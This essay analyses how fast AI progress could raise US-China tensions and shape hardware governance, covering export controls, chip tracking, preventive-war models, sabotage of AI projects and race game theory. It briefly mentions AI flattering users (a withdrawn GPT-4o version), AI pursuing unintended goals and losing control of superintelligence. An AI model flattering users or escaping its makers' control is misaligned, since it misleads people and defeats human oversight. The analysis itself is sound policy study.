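# How rapid AI progress affects US-China tensions and the prospects for controls on AI chips

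## What is hardware governance, and why does it turn on the United States and China?

Hardware governance means regulating artificial intelligence through its chips. Rules can restrict who gets the chips, track where they are, or check what their owners use them for. The idea became a major part of American policy in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* calls this the biggest shift in decades in American policy on technology exports to China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that proposals for an international agreement against catastrophic AI risks also rely largely on controlling hardware.

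The United States and China build the world's strongest AI models, and the US government strongly influences whether Chinese developers can get the best chips. Whether rapid AI progress leads to more hardware governance therefore depends heavily on how it affects relations between the two countries.

### Why AI depends on chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. The best-known examples come from Nvidia, an American company whose H100 chip sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022. A frontier AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks AI inputs. Compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running AI, accounts for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies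 for which a breakdown exists.

General-purpose and outdated chips are poor substitutes for advanced AI chips. CSET's *AI Chips*, an older primer from a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that doing the same AI work on them costs tens to thousands of times more. The number of chips matters too. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, about 27% to better chips, and the rest to longer training runs. A government that can limit both the number and the quality of a rival's chips can therefore restrict the sources of roughly two thirds of that growth.

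A stockpile of chips helps only for a while. In Epoch AI's data, the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Old chips keep working, but newer ones do so much more per dollar and per watt that frontier developers switch to them.

### A supply chain with few makers

Chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI because nobody can copy them like a file and very few firms can make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips. All but Huawei send nearly all their designs to one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and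 Micron in the United States. TSMC then packages the memory and processor together.

Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at a comparable scale or yield, but buyers are looking for one. The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors* cites an industry executive as saying that Nvidia is putting billions of dollars into packaging capacity at another supplier, SPIL. SPIL is also Taiwanese, so the investment does little to spread packaging across more countries.

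China has lost access to parts of this chain. Its chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, so they make advanced chips on older equipment by exposing the same layer several times. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest, as Chan explains in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

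Most of the firms at these chokepoints are not American. The United States influences them through negotiation and through a rule that extends its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the United States agreed terms with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. So when the United States acts "alone" on chips, meaning without China's consent, it often has help from its allies.

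### Denial, tracking and agreed checks

Hardware measures differ in many technical ways, but the most useful way to sort them for US-China relations is by whose consent they need.

| Kind of measure | What it does | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | An export control forbids selling chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers without a government licence | Washington, and allied governments for some equipment |
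| Tracking | Location verification checks by technical means that a chip is in the country where it is allowed to be | Washington, for chips that fall under US export rules |
| Agreed checks | A verification regime combines declarations, inspections and technical checks, so that each party can confirm that the others comply | Washington and Beijing |

Either Washington or Beijing can block sales of American AI chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a strong chip though not its best. The Institute for Progress estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the subsequent rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. But Beijing was reluctant to let Chinese companies buy them, according to Prothom Alo's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*.

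Denial also leaves a gap, because border checks cannot stop a Chinese company from renting computing power over a network from chips in another country, a practice called remote access. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP in the same article. Until a new American rule in November 2026, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence, Reuters reports, and Chinese developers could rent the capacity.

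The United States can require chip tracking on its own by making a location check a condition of export. But China can tell Chinese companies not to buy chips that come with this condition. The condition also would not cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make.

Agreed checks require Beijing's cooperation, because inspectors cannot enter a Chinese data centre without permission. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have trouble inspecting even the licensed buyers of US goods in China. Some monitoring from outside is possible. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody is deliberately hiding them. But surveillance aircraft need access to Chinese airspace, and getting electricity records requires the cooperation of utilities. Satellite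 images also cannot show which program a chip is running.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip or its firmware that reports on or limits the chip's use. The same mechanism can serve denial or tracking if Washington requires it as a condition of sale, or become part of a verification regime if the American and Chinese governments both accept it on their own chips.

### Who decides

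The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It rules on licence applications and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive certain goods only under a licence. The president sets the policy and can reverse it quickly. For example, the president announced the H200 decision in December 2025, and BIS issued the rule in January 2026.

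Congress passes the laws that govern BIS and can order the bureau to report or to act. The Congressional Research Service lists several chip bills, including one that would require the Commerce Secretary to set standards for security mechanisms in chips. Congress can also embarrass the executive, as when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's licensing data in November 2026. The data cover December 2025 to May 2026, when companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, as Mathur recounts in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, since Nvidia says it has stopped shipping those it had licences for.

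In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and data security, has acted as a gatekeeper for American chips. It raised security concerns about one Nvidia chip, the H20, in July 2025, soon after Washington cleared it for sale, and by September it had in effect blacklisted another. The Commerce Ministry handles trade measures, such as the antidumping investigation it opened into American analog chips in September 2025. Beijing has also restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need, and its market regulator has pursued Nvidia under antitrust law. These agencies work within a national policy of making chips at home, and Chan notes that the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the American controls.

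### How the chips divide

By Epoch AI's count, the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips at the end of 2025, of which it attributes 1.12 million to China.

The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same computing power as a given stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million figure as a number of chips, but it makes sense only as H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

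Of the 20.2 million, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the total. Chinese buyers, whom Epoch AI treats as one group, hold 5.5%. The remaining 3.36 million, three times the Chinese figure, are classed as "other".

Most of that remainder probably belongs to ordinary buyers. Epoch AI starts from the chipmakers' sales and assigns them to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, so smaller buyers that disclose little are counted under "other". Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Some of those are likely in China. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, and sales records usually list them as purchases by someone else. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated that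 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1.12 million would raise China's share to about 9%, and adding the upper bound would raise it to about 13%.

The count also assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them rather than to the developer who uses them. The Chinese share of use is higher than the Chinese share of ownership by an unknown amount.

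More recent data show where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap is growing. The American share was 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. Any estimate of the total stock soon goes out of date, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

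### How far apart the models are

The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's top models trailed by "several months or more". *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey of public sources from late October, reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American lead at about 6.5 months.

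On Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model 1,464. Stanford's AI Index reports this as a 2.7% gap, but percentages mean little on such a scale. If the ratings work like chess ratings, a 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Models that are close in everyday preferences can still differ more on harder work. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from July 2026, significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

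China is only months behind despite having so few of the chips. Chan credits more efficient methods, smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress estimates that an American advantage of about 16 times in training compute would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. If that is right, denying China chips would be a way to gain time, and its value would depend on how much happens in AI in those months.

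### The two links

Faster AI progress could change the level of tension between the two countries, and that tension could affect each of these measures, though both steps are open to dispute. Rapid gains could make each government more afraid of the other or of AI itself, and those fears may push policy in different directions. An alarmed US government can deny China more chips or require tracking without consulting China. Agreed checks need both governments' consent, and fear could either make them less willing to cooperate or give them a reason to negotiate.

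## Why might a sudden shift in AI power push the two countries towards conflict?

Two governments can end up in a conflict over AI even if both would rather avoid one. Political scientists explain this in two ways. In a security dilemma, neither government can be sure that the other's precautions are purely defensive. In a commitment problem, the governments understand each other well but cannot make a deal that would hold if their relative strength changed. Better information can ease a security dilemma, but it helps much less with a commitment problem.

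### When precautions look like threats

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The classic account is Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). For example, a state might build up its forces because it fears an attack. Its neighbour sees the forces but not the motive, so it builds up too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later reassessment, notes that such a spiral can lead to war between states whose basic goals are compatible.

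Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI often look the same. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that algorithms for managing supply chains can also coordinate swarms of military drones. The same AI chips can run the algorithms for either purpose.

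Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. James Fearon, in the same collection, guesses that it will help defenders on land, because attackers must cross open ground, which better targeting makes deadlier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance because it could help them invent biological weapons.

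A country's AI power is also harder to measure than its missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues note. Estimates of chip stocks help, but they do not show how capable a rival's models are. Each government may therefore overrate its own position, and in a crisis both could believe they would win.

### When no promise will hold

War is wasteful, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that one reason they sometimes fail is the commitment problem: a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the two sides fail to reach a bargain that would suit both. The declining state may then launch a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop its rival from becoming stronger. It may do this even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the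 peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger.

Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans, which could break up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to take risks.

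A simple model shows when a declining state gains by attacking. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Each values the next period's benefit at a fraction d of the current one, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d) today. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream. The declining state would win a war with probability p now, but only p − D from the next period on. War reduces its total benefit by c.

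If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

p/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it in this period is the entire benefit, 1. From the next period the rising state needs to concede only what its rival could get by fighting at the new odds. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d[(p − D)/(1 − d) − c].

Attacking beats waiting when the upper expression is larger than the lower one, which simplifies to

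**dD/(1 − d) > (1 − p) + (1 − d)c.**

The left side is the present value of the bargaining power the declining state is about to lose. The right side is what it gains by waiting, which is a bigger share in this period and a delay in the cost of any war. This restates Fearon's 1995 condition in terms of the declining state's chance of winning.

If d = 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. With p = 0.5 and c = 3, attacking is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If the declining state's chance of winning is about to drop by 0.15 in a single period, waiting is worth only 1.45, so the state attacks. The condition is met because its left side is 1.35 and its right side is 0.8.

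If the same drop is spread over five periods, at 0.03 each, the left side falls to 0.27 while the right side is still 0.8, so the declining state waits. The same is true in each later period, so it never attacks, even though it ends up as weak as in the sudden case. With these numbers, only a drop of more than about 0.09 in a single period triggers a war.

When power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival for each small loss as it happens, but when the shift is fast, even conceding everything today would not make up for the rival's losses in the years to come. The danger therefore depends on how much AI changes the balance of power in roughly the time it takes the two governments to strike a new bargain.

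Both sides would have done better with a deal. A permanent 30% share would be worth 3 to the declining state, more than the 2 it expects from war. But with no court to enforce the deal, the rising state could cut that share to 5% after a sudden shift, because the declining state could then get only 0.5 by fighting.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different causes of war. One is the advantage of striking first. A state that holds its fire gives its rival the chance to strike first, and that chance suddenly shifts power to the rival. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in one period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

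Powell's test is harder to meet than the condition above, because it is met only if no believable offer could keep the peace. In the worked example, the rising state later takes as much as it can from its rival. Suppose instead that it keeps only what it could win by fighting, and that it would also lose 3 in a war. Then waiting is worth at least 3.7 to the declining state, even if its chance of winning is about to fall to zero, so it has no reason to attack. A sudden shift is therefore dangerous mainly when the declining state expects harsh treatment afterwards.

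Either country could be the declining one, with China facing worse terms in future disputes if American AI pulls away, and the United States facing them if China catches up. Fearon also suggests that a rising state can remedy this by handing over some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating gains in territory. AI chips would suit this purpose because a government can license them in any quantity. Selling chips to China would shrink the shift if Beijing fears an American leap, but enlarge it if Washington fears that China will catch up. Denying chips would have the opposite effect in each case.

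### Why nuclear weapons change the calculation

A war cost of 3 is less than a third of the value of everything at stake. Nuclear war would cost far more. If c is 90, the right side of the condition rises to 9.5. The left side cannot exceed 4.5 for a state with an even chance of winning, because that chance can fall by at most 0.5, so no shift in power would be large enough to justify an attack. Even for a state certain to win today and certain to lose tomorrow, the two sides would only be equal, at 9. The formula also overstates the case for attacking here, because it allows the rising state to take more than everything at stake. With an even chance of winning, attacking is worth −85, compared with 0 for total surrender.

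Fearon's 2025 chapter in Kreps and colleagues argues that advanced AI will not cancel nuclear deterrence. To do that, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could make such a strike harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or moving its weapons at random. A missile shield would not stop warheads smuggled in by sea or hidden near ports.

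If Fearon is right, the shift in power is also smaller than it looks. North Korea has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Likewise, an AI boom that made the United States far richer would not enable it to conquer China. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side willing to run the greater risk can beat the stronger one. He expects AI to matter more in fights over marginal territory, and he worries most about terrorists using it to make weapons of mass destruction.

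Fearon's case leaves at least two gaps. The first is that leaders act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that decision-makers' expectations about AI matter more for stability than how close it really is or what it can do. The model's p, D and c are all guesses made by a few people. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail would expect a huge shift in power. Rendall and colleagues accept that fears of a disarming strike may be unjustified, but warn that such fears could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon himself considers this more likely than a planned attack out of the blue.

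The second gap is that the example assumes nuclear war would be nine times as bad as losing everything in dispute. Leaders who thought their state or regime would not survive a rival's superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might not see nuclear war as so much worse than defeat. They might also hope to keep the fighting limited.

### Sabotage

A preventive attack does not have to start a war. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination alongside missile strikes, and possible targets include chip factories, data centres, power supplies, researchers and the AI models themselves. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, nuclear or otherwise.

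In the worked example, the declining state would lose 1.35 from the sudden shift, so an operation with an even chance of preventing the shift is worth about 0.68 to it. If the state would lose 0.05 by carrying out the operation and 90 in a nuclear war, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below about 0.7%. Openly bombing a superpower's data centres would surely be riskier than that, but quietly corrupting a training run might not be.

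Strong defences are also less likely to deter cheap attacks, Mueller notes, because an attack that costs almost nothing is worth trying even when it will probably fail. But he adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve little. The American AI industry is large and spread across many companies, so a saboteur who crippled one project might only help its competitors. Chinese leaders could also decide they would gain more by spying on American laboratories than by disrupting them.

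Better ways to identify attackers would help both governments by making sabotage riskier without threatening anyone who does not attempt it. Spare capacity would help in a similar way. In Jervis's terms, both are defensive measures that the other side can recognize as defensive.

### The Manhattan Trap and mutual sabotage

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) uses the logic of preventive attack to argue against such a race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If they are right, China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds.

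According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- **China does not understand what is at stake.** In that case China is not racing, and the main reason for an American race disappears.
- **The United States keeps its progress secret.** This would be hard, because a large project leaves traces in energy use, construction and supply chains.
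- **China thinks it has a good chance of winning.** The race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

The argument assumes that AI will bring a decisive advantage. Anyone who agrees with Fearon that it will not has less reason to race or to expect an attack. Some of the conditions under which conflict can be avoided may also hold for now. Chinese developers are only months behind, so Beijing may well think it can keep up. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

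Fear of losing control of AI may not stop a race either. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If that government considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will build superintelligence.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. Their table seems to swap the other two payoffs, since the argument requires that a state racing alone gets 2 and a state holding back alone gets 0. Then a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The payoffs are invented, but they illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the damage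 a race would do. If racing alone were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept the danger of preventive attack and try to build a strategy on it. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which rivals will sabotage any state's bid to dominate through AI, by methods ranging from covertly degrading training runs to physically destroying data centres. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt. The paper compares this with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Its strategy also includes keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands.

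Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND objected to MAIM soon afterwards, and Mazarr restates their criticisms in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the attack. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Mazarr adds that the Cold War comparison is backwards. Deterrence worked then because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

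The point about hundreds of targets counts against a bombing campaign more than against selective sabotage, but the lack of a clear threshold is a problem for both. Secrecy is also hard to combine with deterrence under MAIM. Sabotage is safest for the attacker when nobody can trace it, but a threat only deters a government that knows who is making it and what would trigger it.

Mazarr would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep roughly level in AI, and make their societies and data centres harder to disrupt. His proposal depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps. This matches the case in the worked example where power shifts by 0.03 at a time and nobody attacks. If progress came in larger jumps, the same promises would have to do much more to prevent an attack.

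### How the leading country could reassure its rival

The declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will get later, so the rising state could try to convince it that those terms will be bearable. In the worked example, a modest improvement in those terms would be enough. After a sudden shift, the declining state could expect about 5% of the benefits in each period. It would not attack if it received everything in the current period and could count on about 11% afterwards.

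Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make a narrow promise believable: that it would not threaten the survival of other states even if AI gave it overwhelming power. They find two basic difficulties. Consequences that would deter the United States from breaking the promise today may seem minor once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. By then, the people in power or their intentions may also have changed.

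| What the leader could do | Example | Why a rival might still worry |
|---|---|---|
| Stake its reputation | Publicly pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may no longer need a good reputation, and its voters may not mind a broken promise to a rival |
| Spend money to show good faith | Fund research on making AI models follow their rules | An aggressive state would also pay, to avoid an attack while it grew stronger |
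| Put assets at risk | Keep AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its word | The loss may be small beside the gains, and the leader might take the chips back by force |
| Give up the ability to attack | Build models that refuse to help undermine other states | The rival cannot be sure that no other models exist, or that later models will have the same limits |

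Patell and Guest find the spending option especially weak, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one does. They see more promise in putting assets at risk. The United States could place many chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely. Washington could impose this hardware measure on itself without Beijing's consent. But Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and it is hard to say how many chips would be enough.

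More ordinary measures are available now. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, or give Congress more say over first strikes and covert operations. None of these would reassure Beijing much on its own, and some could backfire. For example, Beijing might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close. Chips that prevent models from acquiring certain dangerous abilities could offer a stronger guarantee, but they may take several years to develop.

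A rival is easier to reassure if it already doubts the threat. Chinese leaders may not be sure that AI can deliver overwhelming power, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it against them. Suppose they think each of these is 70% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all three are true is then about 34%. In the worked example, the declining state attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than 59% likely, so it would not attack at 34%. The leading state can therefore avoid an attack by keeping the rival's fear below that threshold, even if it cannot prove its good intentions.

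A country's efforts to reassure its rival can also conflict with protecting itself. Mueller points out that a country cannot both make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and leave it exposed as a guarantee of good behaviour. He recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its military. The US government has limited control over such exaggeration, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make big claims.

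### Taiwan

A war between the United States and China might have little to do with AI. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises most AI forecasts for either leaving out a conflict over Taiwan or treating it as a fight about AI. China has claimed the island for decades. It is building barges for landing troops and holding more frequent exercises around Taiwan, and some analysts think its armed forces aim to be ready for a war by 2027. Slower economic growth and an ageing population could also convince Chinese leaders that their chances will only get worse. The essay, which was not written by an expert on China, does not predict a war but argues that one could well start before either government takes advanced AI seriously.

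Not every rise in tension should be blamed on AI, but AI-related and economic motives for conflict are hard to separate. If China's leaders expect economic problems to weaken their country, they already have a motive for preventive war, and an American lead in AI would strengthen it. Fearon thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, though the defenders could adapt. Mueller notes that in a war over the island, either side might attack the other's AI industry to gain leverage or weaken its economy.

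Taiwan is also especially hard to bargain over because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. Control of the island could affect the balance of power as well as being a prize in itself. Fearon's later work, which Powell summarises, finds that states can bargain peacefully over a source of power if they can divide it finely, because each small concession shifts the balance only a little. A concession that causes a large shift all at once can lead to war. Governments can make small concessions on chip exports, but they cannot hand over Taiwan's chip industry a little at a time.

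China might gain less than this suggests. The essay predicts that a full-scale war would destroy much of the industry, and that China would struggle to win over or replace TSMC's engineers. Everyone would lose access to Taiwanese chips. The United States would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make, while Chinese factories, though less advanced, might keep running. It is unclear which country would end up with more compute.

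A Taiwan crisis could lead the US to either tighten or loosen its chip controls. In a war, Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. But the essay also describes a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan or seizes a few outlying islands, and the two sides negotiate a settlement. American leaders who did not think advanced AI was very important might then agree to loosen export controls in exchange for peace.

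## Is fast AI progress more dangerous than slow progress?

In the worked example of a preventive war, only a sudden loss of power leads to an attack, which suggests that fast progress is more dangerous. But slow progress gives two suspicious governments more years to misjudge each other. In separate chapters of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a quick and visible advance to AGI could be safer than a slow one, while Miles Brundage argues that the pace of the race itself makes disasters likely.

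### Long uncertainty or a hurried race

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when no government can be sure what its rival's AI can do or what the rival would fight over. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders understood each other poorly and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake.

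She also expects AGI to help prevent crises once it exists. Leaders could use it to simulate how a blockade or a round of sanctions would look from the other side. The two countries could run separate simulations if they shared some standards for the assumptions and outputs. Kreps accepts that such forecasts could be wrong, and that a country that opens up while its rival stays secretive could be at a disadvantage. Her case for speed therefore depends partly on hardware governance. She proposes tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, which would show what each side is building without intrusive inspections.

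Brundage worries that developers skip safety work when they hurry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but outside testers now typically get days or weeks to examine them. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But if they explained all of it, fewer known flaws would reach the public, such as the flattery of users that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

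He also thinks governments will react too slowly. Automated military systems could respond to each other so fast that they start a "flash war" before any human can step in. Cold War leaders had years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, yet they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

Most of Brundage's evidence on skipped safety work comes from competition between companies, several of them in the same country. This evidence does not separate the effect of speed from the effect of rivalry. A developer with a big lead could advance quickly and still test its models properly, while two close rivals might cut corners even if progress were slow.

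To illustrate with invented numbers, if each year of uncertainty before AGI carried a 1% chance of war, the total risk would be about 18% over 20 years but only about 5% over 5 years. The shorter route would be safer unless the rush raised the yearly risk to about 4% or more. Kreps and Brundage in effect disagree about whether the yearly risk would rise enough to cancel the benefit of a shorter period.

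### How their assumptions look in late 2026

Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then fits Brundage's view better, although he was too early in expecting AI to be superhuman at nearly all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. By December 2026 AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but it was still unreliable at other work. OpenAI estimated that, when given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October.

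A shorter timeline does not refute Kreps, because if the danger lies in the years before AGI, an early arrival would shorten the dangerous period. Her argument depends much more on her other assumption, that there is moderate transparency, with the main governments and companies able to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress even if the details stay secret.

The United States and China have only a partial picture of each other's AI progress today. Researchers can estimate how many chips each country has, and anyone can test the models that Chinese developers publish for download. But the number of chips smuggled into China is very uncertain, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released. China has more reason than the United States to fear a sudden advance by its rival, and it also has less information about American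 capabilities than the United States has about Chinese ones.

The collection's editors think the answer depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If it does, a faster race would also be more secretive, and Kreps's combination of speed and openness would be hard to achieve.

### When is it rational to hold back?

Game theorists study this kind of problem by reducing it to players, choices and payoffs. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did than if both did.

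*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root 2026), models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game. In the starting version, the two economies grow most if both governments cooperate, but if each government chooses only once, both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds of play and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The outlook improves only when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AI to more actors, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. These dangers could give both governments a reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of advanced AI.

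*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how large a shared danger must be to make restraint possible. In its model, two identical countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster pace that neglects safety. One country is certain to get AGI first, and the winner receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance of winning, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, representing the risk of catastrophe.

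If its rival is holding back, a country will hold back too when

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.**

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, which equals the improvement in its odds multiplied by the size of the prize. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. The table shows one country's payoffs for a smaller and a larger risk of catastrophe.

| Risk of catastrophe | This country's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival accelerates |
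|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | Hold back | 6 | 3 |
| c = 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| c = 3 | Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| c = 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, neither wants to accelerate if the other holds back, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to. Both holding back and both accelerating are therefore stable outcomes, which makes this a coordination problem.

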